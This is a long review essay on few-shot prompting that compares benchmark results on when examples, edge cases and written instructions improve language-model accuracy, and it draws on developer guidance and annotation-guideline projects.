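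The arithmetic test used only the three Llama-2 models, with 16 examples. On complex problems, cluttering all the examples cut the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the two larger models held steady or improved slightly. On simple problems, the largest model dropped from 73.5% to 67.1% and the middle one gained 1.5 points. The middle model was also hurt less by the unusual film reviews than the largest, so size alone doesn't reliably predict which models edge cases will mislead.

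### Share, resemblance and model strength

The results for and against edge cases conflict less when we account for the share of edge cases in the prompt. In *EdgeLM*, Llama-3.1-8B did best when one to four of the five examples were corrected mistakes, and lost nearly all the benefit when all five were. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, performance on ordinary queries barely fell when a quarter of the examples were unusual, but fell sharply when three-quarters or more were. The safe share surely varies by task, but both experiments favour keeping some ordinary examples in the prompt.

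An example's resemblance to the query also matters. A mistake on a similar input shows the model a distinction it needs for the query, whereas a review containing negation helps little with one that has none. In both Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's experiment and Zhao and Yu's test on image questions, mistakes matched to the query helped, but random ones didn't.

Unusual examples can do more harm when they resemble the ordinary ones. When Qiu and colleagues made the unusual reviews longer and wordier than the ordinary ones, including a small share of them among the examples did less harm, possibly because the models could more easily treat them as a separate kind of input. This is a problem for near misses, which are meant to look almost the same as ordinary examples.

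Stronger models generally tolerate edge cases better, but they don't always need them. Gemma-4-31B got 99.9% of the unusual reviews right after seeing only ordinary ones, whereas Qwen2.5-72B rose from 80.2% to 99.0% when a quarter of the examples were unusual. *MedErrBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find and correct errors in medical texts, compared easy, medium and hard examples in Chinese. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly did best with hard examples and a Doubao model with medium ones, while DeepSeek-V3 corrected errors best after easy ones. Gemini also had the lowest scores, so it may have gained most from hard examples because it had the most room to improve.

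### One or two edge cases in a fixed prompt

Most people would write a prompt with one or two carefully chosen edge cases among ordinary examples, and use the same set for every query. Neither *EdgeLM* nor Qiu and colleagues tested such a prompt. The method in *EdgeLM* can pick a different edge case for each query, which a fixed prompt can't do. Qiu and colleagues always replaced at least a quarter of the examples, and made the replacements without considering which misreading each would rule out.

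Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested prompts in which two of the eight examples were ones the model had got wrong. Compared with prompts that had none, average F1 fell by 2.7 points for Mistral-7B and 1.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, and rose by 0.3 for the other two models. However, they drew the two hard examples at random from the model's mistakes. Some apparent mistakes are disputes about the correct label, as re-examining errors in argument classification showed, so a randomly chosen one may teach the model a doubtful label.

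*Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023) tested the effect of adding one example to an otherwise unchanged prompt for detecting toxic comments. With the original prompt, the model flagged 1,441 of 5,000 comments. After the researchers added an extremely abusive comment, correctly labelled as toxic, it flagged 1,166. They suggest that the model treats examples as typical of their category, so an extreme example raises the threshold for calling a comment toxic. The result shows that adding a single toxic example can make the model flag substantially fewer comments, but the researchers didn't report whether the new labels were more accurate.

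The shop could make the same mistake by adding a furious demand for a refund in capital letters to make sure the model catches the worst cases. The model might then overlook polite requests. "Lovely shop, but please return my money" is a better choice because it shows how mild a refund request can be. To test whether it helps, the shop would have to replace one ordinary example with it, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and score ordinary and unusual messages separately, because a gain on a few unusual messages could disappear in the overall average.

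## Benchmark comparisons: prompts with and without examples

The shop's most basic test is to run the same messages through two prompts, one with the examples and one without. Published benchmarks make this comparison on a larger scale. Because the model and queries stay the same, the difference between the few-shot and zero-shot scores measures what the examples add beyond the model's training and the instruction.

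The difference in benchmark scores between prompts with and without examples doesn't measure how much of the task the examples convey. If a model labels 97 of 100 messages correctly from the instruction alone, adding examples can gain at most three points, even if the same examples would convey the whole task to a model given no instruction. A small gain may therefore mean only that the model could already do the task without examples.

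Adding examples can also change many answers while barely changing the score. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K. It got 183 wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight, but the examples had corrected 92 answers and spoiled 91 others. Any change to a prompt can alter the steps of a long calculation, so a gain of a point or two on a few hundred queries is weak evidence that the examples conveyed anything.

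### Worked solutions in mathematics

In mathematics, an example usually includes a worked solution as well as the answer. Cheng and colleagues tested whether such examples still help newer models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Every prompt included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

The zero-shot prompt scored highest once Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring program to parse boxed answers. Eight examples had appeared to help because the original program took the last number in a reply as the answer, and so marked many boxed answers wrong. The examples ended with "So the answer is" and a number, and models given them replied in a form the program could parse.

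Under the original scoring, the examples still helped when everything but their closing phrase was blanked out, but not when they were blanked out completely. So the examples had conveyed an output format, which an instruction could probably have conveyed too.

After correcting the scoring, the study tested seven ways of choosing eight examples, including random selection, similarity search and maximal marginal relevance. The results were mostly about equal to the zero-shot score or below it. Using fewer examples rarely helped, and the occasional gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points. Examples with solutions written by stronger models worked better than the usual ones but rarely beat the zero-shot prompt. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which scored slightly higher on MATH with six of these examples than with none.

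Examples still clearly helped weaker models such as Llama-2-7B, the original Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, but not Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen2.5-1.5B is newer than the two 7-billion-parameter models and could do without examples despite being smaller, probably because its training had included many more worked solutions.

Cheng and colleagues concluded that strong models largely ignore the examples. They found support for this in Qwen2.5-72B, which was hardly affected when half of the words in the examples were replaced with "XXX". But *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that examples lowered scores substantially, which couldn't happen if the models ignored them completely. Mathstral, a mathematics model, scored at most 74.1% with human-written solutions from GSM8K's training data in the prompt, compared with 83.8% without them. A Qwen model scored at most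 83.4% with them, compared with 88.6% without. The models may have imitated the human solutions when their own approach would have worked better.

Worked examples are more useful when the model wouldn't otherwise use the right evidence. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) scores models' estimates of dementia risk by the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher risk score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The models averaged 0.552 with no examples, 0.563 with no examples but with written reasoning, and 0.648 with worked examples.

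The examples also changed Qwen3-8B's reasoning. It included neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases, up from 13%, and in 40%, up from 1%, it included a warning that another illness might explain the findings. A written checklist of these signs might have had a similar effect. The score with examples, 0.648, is still poor for a medical test.

### Reasoning models and the DeepSeek warning

*DeepSeek-R1* warns that few-shot prompts consistently make the model worse, but it gives no scores, tasks or number of examples to support the warning. Its main results table includes one few-shot test, the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP. R1 scored 92.2 with three examples, the best result of any version in the table, but the table gives no zero-shot score for comparison. The paper doesn't show how large the harm is or how widely it applies, and R1's large gain from examples on Amazon reviews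 shows that "consistently" is too strong.

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for R1 and 13 other models. Each question described a penalty shootout between two teams, gave a shot-by-shot commentary and asked who had won. The rules had seven versions, including one in which teams scored by missing the net and another in which the lowest score won. For each version, each model answered 100 questions without examples and 100 with three solved examples.

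Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 81.8% when the prompt included examples. The two reasoning models, R1 and a version of Nemotron, got every question right without examples. With examples, they averaged 92.1% and 97.0%, respectively, over the seven versions.

Part of the overall fall in accuracy occurred because the few-shot questions all came from the harder half of the zero-shot questions, the ones that fewer models had answered correctly. If every zero-shot error had been in that half, accuracy on it would have been 89.2%, so harder questions can account for at most 5.4 of the 12.8 points. They can't account for any of the reasoning models' losses, since those models had answered every zero-shot question correctly.

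Accuracy under the ordinary rules fell by almost as much, from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the strange rules weren't the cause either. Albright and colleagues suspect that the models weren't used to the question-and-answer layout. The examples may also have hurt because the question already stated every rule, which left them little to convey, and they added three other matches that the model had to keep separate from the one it was judging.

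Adding examples raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 78% to 98% on the version where the lowest score won, so the examples seem to have corrected a rule it had misapplied. On the other six versions, examples lowered its average accuracy from 100% to 96.3%.

### News topics, irony and sarcasm

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared prompts with no examples and with four on five labelling tasks. GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B did each task twice, once answering directly and once after an instruction to think step by step. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged so that every label counts equally, first without examples and then with four:

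| Task | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, step by step | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 87.9 → 88.5 | 86.7 → 88.1 | 78.3 → 86.0 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| Types of question | 92.6 → 93.4 | 92.3 → 93.4 | 81.8 → 78.3 | 76.0 → 85.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.3 → 96.0 | 95.3 → 96.2 | 92.9 → 93.8 | 90.6 → 92.8 |
| Irony in tweets | 85.9 → 86.7 | 86.0 → 89.2 | 44.0 → 60.7 | 66.1 → 78.2 |
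| Sarcasm in tweets | 75.0 → 76.0 | 75.3 → 78.2 | 32.0 → 42.3 | 53.0 → 63.1 |

Adding examples improved GPT-5.2's score in all ten comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.2 points. The gains were larger for irony and sarcasm, but only when the model reasoned first. When it answered directly, those two tasks gained about as little as the others. Film reviews gained less than a point with or without reasoning. These results only partly support Guo and colleagues' observation that examples helped the model more on subjective tasks, since they class film reviews as subjective too.

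Adding examples raised Qwen3-8B's score by more than 10 points in four comparisons and lowered it by 3.5 in one. Qwen also had more room to improve than GPT-5.2. On irony with step-by-step reasoning, Qwen gained 12 points and GPT-5.2 gained 3, but the gains were much closer as a share of each model's gap to a perfect score, at 36% and 23%.

On news topics, the gains from step-by-step reasoning and from examples partly overlapped. Qwen scored 83.9 with reasoning alone, 86.0 with examples alone, and 85.0 with both. On irony, the two complemented each other, with scores of 66.1 for reasoning alone, 60.7 for examples alone, and 78.2 for both.

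The zero-shot instruction asked the model to choose from a list of labels without defining them. This is a serious omission for sarcasm, because the people who wrote the tweets labeled them, and only they know what they meant. Answering directly, Qwen got 32.1% of the sarcasm labels right, far worse than flipping a coin, so its idea of sarcasm must have differed systematically from the writers'. Four examples raised this to 43.9%, still below half. The examples improved on a bare list of labels, but a definition of sarcasm might have done so too.

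### An agent without its example

Examples made a far larger difference in a test of agents, which are systems in which a model issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, tested agents in a simulated household called ALFWorld, in an online shop, and on questions that required looking things up in Wikipedia. Each setting had 55 tasks. These are the numbers solved with examples and then without:

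| Model | Household | Online shop | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 → 3 | 45 → 37 | 16 → 19 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46 → 6 | 39 → 45 | 15 → 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 → 33 | 39 → 20 | 17 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 → 35 | 43 → 38 | 24 → 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 → 39 | 42 → 46 | 17 → 16 |

On the household task, GPT-4o fell from 89% with an example to 5% without one. The few-shot prompt already described the task in some detail, listing twelve permitted actions, such as "take (object) from (receptacle)", and giving rules, such as going to an object before using it. The example was a complete episode in which an agent has to put a spray bottle on a toilet. The agent lists likely places for the bottle and checks the cabinets in turn. It opens one that is closed, takes the bottle, walks to the toilet and puts the bottle down.

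The episode shows details that the list of actions leaves out. Commands need the number of the object, as in "go to cabinet 1". The agent issues one command at a time and waits for a reply, searches the most likely places first, and keeps track of what it's holding. When a command fails, the simulator returns only "Nothing happens", so a model that words its commands slightly wrong gets little help in correcting them. The example more likely taught GPT-4o how to operate the simulator than what the task meant, since GPT-4o could surely already interpret an instruction to put a spray bottle on a toilet.

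The example mistakenly ends with a "put" command, although the instructions describe "put" as unsupported and specify "move" instead. In a sample run, the agent followed the example's procedure but used "move", as instructed.

Without examples, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 11 and 10 fewer household tasks, while the other models completed between 19 and 46 fewer. The reasoning models may have worked out from the simulator's replies what the example would have shown them. Examples had no consistent effect in the other two settings. Two models did better on the shopping tasks without them, and no model's total on the Wikipedia questions changed by more than three. Examples that show how to search an encyclopedia don't supply the facts that a new question needs.

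These models are about two years old, and later ones have had much more training as agents. A fall as steep as GPT-4o's may no longer happen in a simulator this simple, but it still could with private software whose commands weren't in any model's training data.

### From a handful to hundreds

GPT-3's prompt could hold at most about 100 examples. By 2024, models could read prompts hundreds of times longer, and researchers tested how far adding examples would keep improving results. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples and found large gains over few-shot prompts on many tasks. They also found that enough examples could override associations from training. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy could keep rising into the thousands of examples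 when a task had many possible labels, and that retrieving similar examples mattered less as the prompt grew.

Later comparisons have found earlier limits. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini on six benchmarks with 200 questions each. They used collections of 100, 200 or 300 solved questions in three ways. They put the whole collection in the prompt, retrieved the five most similar to each query, or had a program use the collection to improve the instruction. The table shows accuracy on three of the benchmarks and the average over all six:

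| Prompt | Elementary mathematics | Logical fallacies | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 54.5% | 78.0% | 90.0% | 74.5% |
| 100 examples | 62.5% | 81.5% | 88.5% | 76.9% |
| 200 examples | 60.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% | 77.8% |
| 300 examples | 58.5% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 76.9% |
| 5 retrieved from 100 | 60.5% | 79.0% | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| 5 retrieved from 200 | 65.5% | 80.0% | 89.0% | 77.3% |
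| 5 retrieved from 300 | 66.0% | 85.5% | 87.5% | 78.3% |
| Instruction improved with 100 | 51.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% | 74.1% |
| Instruction improved with 200 | 56.0% | 75.0% | 88.5% | 74.3% |
| Instruction improved with 300 | 53.0% | 77.5% | 89.5% | 74.0% |

On elementary mathematics, including every example in the prompt helped less as the collection grew, while retrieving a few examples worked better with a larger collection. Five examples retrieved from 300 did at least as well on average as all 300, at a fraction of the prompt length. On BoolQ, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, no prompt with examples beat the prompt without them.

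One question is worth half a point on each benchmark, and differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best prompt on any benchmark they tested. But those two were often close variants of the same method, so the test doesn't show that examples made no difference. The gain of 11.5 points on elementary mathematics is probably real, even though it is the best of nine results.

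That gain seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that examples don't help with mathematics. The results probably differ because GPT-4o-mini had to reply with only the letter of the correct option, so it couldn't work through the problem in writing. A similar solved problem may help a model more when it has to answer in one step.

The useful number of examples also depends on how many labels the model must distinguish. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* tested prompts with up to 50 examples for classifying reviews into five levels. R1 did best with 30 and GPT-4o with 40. On Golchin and colleagues' task with 50 categories, randomly chosen examples were still improving results at 200.

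*Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) tested how well eight models with 8 to 20 billion weights classify the reasons one research paper cites another. Three examples did not cover every category, so the study also tried six, but its sample was too small to show whether the wider coverage improved accuracy.

### Better examples or better instructions

In automatic prompt optimisation, a program writes the prompt by trying variants on labelled cases and keeping the ones that score best. It can use those cases to choose examples or to rewrite the instruction, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

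*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that choosing examples by simple random search could beat elaborate methods of rewriting instructions, and that optimising both worked best. By contrast, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that its optimised instructions, without any examples, outperformed prompts from an earlier optimiser that tuned instructions and examples together. GEPA uses a language model to diagnose errors from records of failed attempts and revise the instructions.

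Krazius and colleagues also found that solved questions helped more as examples in the prompt than as material for improving the instruction. Their program split the solved questions in half. It ran the current instruction on one half, showed GPT-4o-mini the questions that were answered incorrectly and asked for a better instruction. It then used the other half to pick the best revision, and repeated the process for up to three rounds. The improved instructions averaged 74.0% to 74.3%, no better than the original instruction's 74.5%. Adding the same solved questions to the prompt as examples raised scores by 1.3 to 3.8 points.

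This was a weak test of instructions, because a small model had only three rounds to correct its own instructions. The cheat sheets that GPT-4.1 wrote for Honda and colleagues were much more useful, so the value of a description depends partly on which model writes it.

The type of mistake probably matters as well. A program that analyzes failures can write a useful instruction when many of them share an identifiable cause, such as a skipped step or the wrong output format. Krazius and colleagues' prompts already fixed the output format, which left less for a rewritten instruction to correct. Examples did better than the improved instructions on logical fallacies, fact-checking and elementary mathematics. In the mathematics task, the model wasn't allowed to write out its steps, so advice on how to work through a problem would have been hard to apply. An improved instruction scored highest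 on questions about social situations, at 79.0%, but only half a point above the best prompt with examples.

### Models of late 2026

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is the newest model in these comparisons. Examples improved its performance slightly on every task, but Guo and colleagues tested it on familiar tasks whose labels it could mostly interpret without them.

Later models can still gain a lot from examples when the prompt doesn't state the task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on the networks of fruit names, with 0, 2, 8 and 32 examples and little or no reasoning. The stronger models improved substantially with more examples. Scrambling the sequence of names from which a model has to work out the query's network clearly changed the scores, so the models weren't just using the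 examples to eliminate unlikely answers.

The zero-shot prompt never stated the rule, so the gain shows that recent models can learn it from examples, but not that 32 examples work better than a sentence stating it.

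## Practice: developers' guidance and annotation projects

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the guide to its current Claude models, describes examples as among the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of the output. It recommends examples that resemble the real inputs, cover edge cases, and "vary enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns". The Japanese names in Tamkin and colleagues' storage folders were one such pattern.

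In October 2025, Anthropic recommended three to five examples and added that more would work better, especially for complex tasks. It still recommended three to five in June 2026. Three to five examples are enough to show both of the shop's labels several times, but too few to cover a task with dozens of labels, such as the 77 kinds of banking request that Xin and colleagues used.

Developers disagree most about reasoning models. Anthropic recommends giving them worked examples, each with a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. OpenAI and DeepSeek advise starting without examples. Neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek gives measurements to support its advice on examples. The advice may differ because the models do, or because the developers tried different kinds of example.

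Software can now replace some examples. For classification, Anthropic recommends features that restrict the model to a fixed format or a list of valid labels. The shop could use these to limit the answers to "refund request" and "other", and would then need examples only to convey the rule that separates the two.

Nearly all the sample prompts in Anthropic's guide are written instructions, as in OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2. One long block for agents that handle payments covers account numbers, approvals and messages sent in someone else's name, but contains no worked examples.

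### Edge cases without a "laundry list"

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) reports that teams put "a laundry list of edge cases" into a prompt to spell out every rule the model should follow. It advises against this and recommends a set of "diverse, canonical examples" instead. This conflicts less with the advice to cover edge cases than it first seems to, because the post objects to listing them as rules. The reason it gives is that models recall the contents of a prompt less accurately as the prompt gets longer, so every addition can make recall worse.

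The two pieces of advice are compatible if the edge cases are few and each one stands for a wider group. Listing exceptions one at a time is inefficient because, as Goldman and Kearns explained, each example may rule out only one wrong rule. In controlled experiments, a few edge cases could help, but a prompt full of them could mislead the model. A user with room for five examples still has to decide how many should be typical and how many borderline, and Anthropic reports no test of how to divide them.

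Anthropic also recommends starting with a minimal prompt on the best available model, then adding instructions and examples to fix the failures that appear in testing. Each failure is evidence of which wrong rule the model is following, which helps developers choose what to add. This method only fixes failures that the test messages trigger, so a shop that tests on ordinary messages will add nothing about store credit.

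Developers see how a wide range of customers use their models, experience that outside researchers lack. But customers who add examples often rewrite the instructions at the same time, and nobody can tell which change helped without running the old and new prompts on the same inputs. People are also more likely to report prompts that worked. Anthropic has kept its advice on relevance, variety and edge cases almost unchanged since October 2025, through several generations of models. This may be because the advice works across models, or because Anthropic has not retested it.

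### A library of worked cases

Mike Caulfield, who develops methods for checking claims online, argues that instructions alone don't work for some tasks. In *The “Model Library” Approach to Prompting* (Caulfield, 2026), he describes a prompt for writing short fact-checks of photographs. Each one should explain what people think the photo shows, what it really is, whether it supports the claim, and how the claim fits the rest of the evidence.

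In his example, a social media post used a genuine photo of the US vice president's wife without her wedding ring to hint at trouble in the marriage. The fact-check notes that she attended the event with her husband and had already explained why she often leaves the ring off. It ends with other evidence that the marriage was continuing as usual.

A simpler prompt would list the four points and tell the model to fill them in. Caulfield expects this to fail because models follow such lists too mechanically. For example, a model told to end with the broader evidence for or against the claim will often try to present both sides, but in this case there was no significant evidence on the other side. He gives the model worked examples instead. In a commentary on the post, Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, describes this as a move from giving instructions to giving examples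 of the reasoning expected (Downes, 2026).

The wedding-ring case would be ambiguous by itself, since it also fits the rule "end by dismissing the claim". A library would also need a case where the evidence supports the claim, and probably one where the evidence is mixed.

Caulfield uses the prompt in a small business that writes tests for AI products, so he has practical experience with it and an interest in its success. He doesn't compare the prompt with a better instruction, such as "If the evidence points one way, don't invent another side".

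### From a missed disease to a new clause

Annotation projects usually keep better records, because they can score each change against labels people have already agreed on. Before the main work begins, annotators label a small batch, compare their answers and revise the guidelines. When a case is labeled incorrectly, they can add it as an example or write a clause that covers it.

Suppose the shop's model labels "The lamp has a crack, I'm disappointed" as a refund request. The owner could add this message to the prompt with the label "other", or add the rule "A complaint counts only if the customer asks for money back". The model has to infer the reason from the example, whereas the rule states it and applies to every product. But the rule also determines the label for messages the owner may not have considered, such as "Please put this right".

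Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, turned failures into clauses. Their models had to find terms such as diseases and chemicals in medical abstracts, using guidelines written for human annotators. Each model labelled ten abstracts, and then revised the guidelines to fix its most common kind of error. One revision by GPT-5 went as follows:

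1. GPT-5 missed seven mentions that belonged under "disease class", the label for a family of diseases. For example, it labelled none of the three conditions in "a family with microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature".
2. It compared these with mentions it had labelled correctly, and concluded that it was overlooking conditions that appeared in a list of features.
3. It wrote a rule to label every condition in such a list, except for general biological processes and words that only modify another noun, such as "gene".
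4. It added the rule to the guidelines, with sample phrases, and labelled the ten abstracts again.

The number of misses fell from seven to one. GPT-5 also corrected five disease names that it had previously labelled as modifiers. But in a sentence about an inherited disorder "characterized by copper accumulation", it now labelled "copper accumulation" as a disease class, which it had correctly left unlabelled the first time. The new clause covered lists of a disorder's features, and GPT-5 applied it too broadly.

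Kim and colleagues then tested the guidelines on 100 other abstracts from each of three collections. The table shows F1 with a short prompt, with the original guidelines and with the revised ones. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right label and marked exactly the right words.

| Collection | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases (NCBI Disease) | 0.46 → 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.40 → 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.31 → 0.55 → 0.56 |
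| Chemicals and diseases (BC5CDR) | 0.80 → 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.68 → 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.58 → 0.64 → 0.65 |
| Six kinds of term (BioRED) | 0.74 → 0.76 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.45 → 0.53 → 0.54 |

The original guidelines raised F1 by 0.12 on average, and the revisions added another 0.02. The guidelines probably helped most on the NCBI collection because it follows conventions that a model couldn't infer, such as giving a separate label to a disease name that modifies another noun.

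The gains from revision were statistically significant for Gemini on all three collections, for GPT-5 on one and for DeepSeek on none. Ten abstracts are too few to reveal every common error. In a pilot with three smaller models, neither the original nor the revised guidelines helped consistently.

Kim and colleagues didn't try adding the missed phrases to the prompt as examples, and the original guidelines already contained some examples. So their results show that written conventions help, but not whether a clause works better than an example.

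### Fifteen labelled texts and a better definition

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goldsmith*, automated the writing of a definition for projects that have only a few expert labels. On their main task, GPT-5.5 had to find the names of people, organisations and places in 52 languages. Their system, Goldsmith, starts with a short definition and 15 labelled texts chosen to cover different languages, labels and lengths. In each round, it does the following:

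1. It labels all 15 texts using the current definition, and a program scores the errors.
2. GPT-5.5 sees the worst failures alongside the right answers, and explains how the definition caused them.
3. GPT-5.5 writes several new definitions. It may change the rules but may not copy in any of the examples.
4. The system tests each new definition on the same 15 texts and keeps one only if the error score falls.

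Goldsmith's best definition got 14 of the 15 texts right. Rewriting the definition without information about the errors got 7 right, and three established optimisation methods got between 9 and 12. However, these are the same texts that the system used to choose its revisions. The results on other texts were:

| Set-up | F1 |
|---|---|
| Initial definition | 0.724 |
| Goldsmith's definition | 0.728 |
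| Goldsmith's definition with retrieved examples | 0.740 |
| The same, after correcting 193 more texts and adding them to the pool of examples | 0.817 |

The new definition accounts for only 0.005 of the 0.094 total gain, and most of the rest came after the 193 corrections. In another test with Goldsmith's definition, retrieving examples from a pool of correctly labelled texts raised F1 from 0.723 with no examples to 0.792 with five and 0.803 with 14.

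The definition seems to have fitted the 15 texts too closely. It gained a clause that counts "God" or "Lord" as a person when the text addresses a deity by that name, and another that excludes "price or index acronyms". Each clause is so narrow that it probably came from a single text. Li and colleagues also published a shorter prompt, labelled as the deployed version, that lacks both clauses, so the scores on the 15 texts and on the other texts may come from slightly different definitions.

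When Li and colleagues put the initial definition back into the full system, F1 fell from 0.817 to 0.666, but this large drop is weak evidence that the new definition mattered much more. The initial definition had scored 0.724 without any retrieved examples or corrections, and it is unclear why adding correct examples would lower the score.

When classifying the relation between two names in a sentence, Goldsmith's full system found 72.7% of the relations, compared with 19.8% for the initial prompt. The system also used retrieved examples and corrected texts, so the improvement can't be credited to the definition alone. Li and colleagues describe a simpler prompt that contains the 15 labelled texts as fixed examples, but their main results don't include it. Including it would have shown whether turning the examples into a definition was worth the effort.

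### Keeping both the example and the rule

A project can also store each failure as an example and write a rule from it. ANT-OR, a system described by Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, does both. Three copies of a model label each input and explain their answers, and a fourth chooses the final label. When a copy gets an input wrong, ANT-OR finds two similar inputs that it got right, and a model writes down what distinguishes the failure from them. This resembles Winston's near misses, except that the system states the difference in words. ANT-OR then merges similar rules and discards any that only one failure supports.

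For each new query, ANT-OR retrieves similar stored examples and adds them to the prompt with the rules derived from them. Ke and colleagues tested what happened on four text tasks when they removed the rules or the retrieval step. The figures are percentages correct:

| Version | Medical terms | Disease privacy | Billing | Social posts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 35.9 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 65.0 | 71.8 |
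| Without written rules | 34.9 | 91.2 | 87.6 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Without retrieved examples | 27.4 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 63.8 | 69.5 |

On average, both parts seem to help, but on different tasks. Nearly all the benefit of retrieval came from medical terms, where an example can show exactly which words to mark. The rules helped most on billing, which has 31 categories, and on social posts, which have 15. Removing retrieval slightly improved results on billing. These comparisons don't fully separate the two effects, because the rules normally enter the prompt with the retrieved examples, so removing retrieval may have removed some rules too.

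Rewriting the instructions had a different effect from adding these rules. When a single model labelled social posts, retrieved examples raised accuracy from 54.2% to 63.3%, while automatically rewriting the instructions lowered it to 52.9%. When the task was sorting images into three categories, automatic rewriting raised accuracy from 49.1% to 81.3%, compared with 59.2% for retrieved examples. Neither examples nor instructions were consistently better, even within one study.

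### Borderline cases in grading and moderation

Companies also use models to grade other outputs or check them against a policy, and somebody has to decide the policy's borderline cases first.

To settle such cases, Ke and colleagues had ten people label about 50 items from each task and list the rules that confused them. The researchers then gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. After that, five of the ten independently labelled each of 1,500 items. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement, they scored 83.5 on billing. They scored only 44.6 on social posts and 38.8 on disease privacy, so the detailed rules had not produced a single shared boundary on those two tasks.

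One of the tasks, judging how relevant a text is to an image, is similar to grading. A single model scored 88.4% with the basic prompt and 87.2% with retrieved examples. Four methods of rewriting the instructions lowered its score further, to between 83.6% and 86.5%. ANT-OR reached only 89.0%. Examples and rules therefore added little on this task, though people's score of 96.9% suggests that the model had room to improve.

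The human score is slightly inflated compared with a model's, because a person's answer counted as correct if just one of the other four annotators agreed, while a model's answer had to match at least two of the five.

The scoring method also hides how models handle borderline cases. On a task with two labels, such as disease privacy, both answers count as correct when the annotators split three to two. A model can't be marked wrong on the most disputed items, so its accuracy reflects how well it handles the clearer ones.

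A different weakness of the agreement score is that it can stay high even when the model is often wrong. Ke and colleagues treated the model as a sixth annotator, so ten of the 15 pairs of annotators contain only people. On one image task, a model with the basic prompt was right only 40.2% of the time, yet the agreement score was 76.2, compared with 81.3 for people alone. On disease privacy, adding ANT-OR raised agreement above the human level, probably because it tended to side with the majority.

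Goldsmith also uses a model as a grader, but in a more limited role. The grader scores each answer so that people can check the texts with the lowest scores first, but it doesn't decide which labels are correct. In Li and colleagues' tests, the corrections came from the existing answer key rather than from expert reviewers, who might have disagreed about the hardest texts.

A shop that uses a model to grade its staff's replies could start by collecting the replies its managers disagree about. If the managers settle each case and record the reason, they can use some of these replies as examples and keep the rest for testing. Comparing the model's grades on the test replies with the managers' decisions would show whether the model applies the shop's policy or only grades as most people would.
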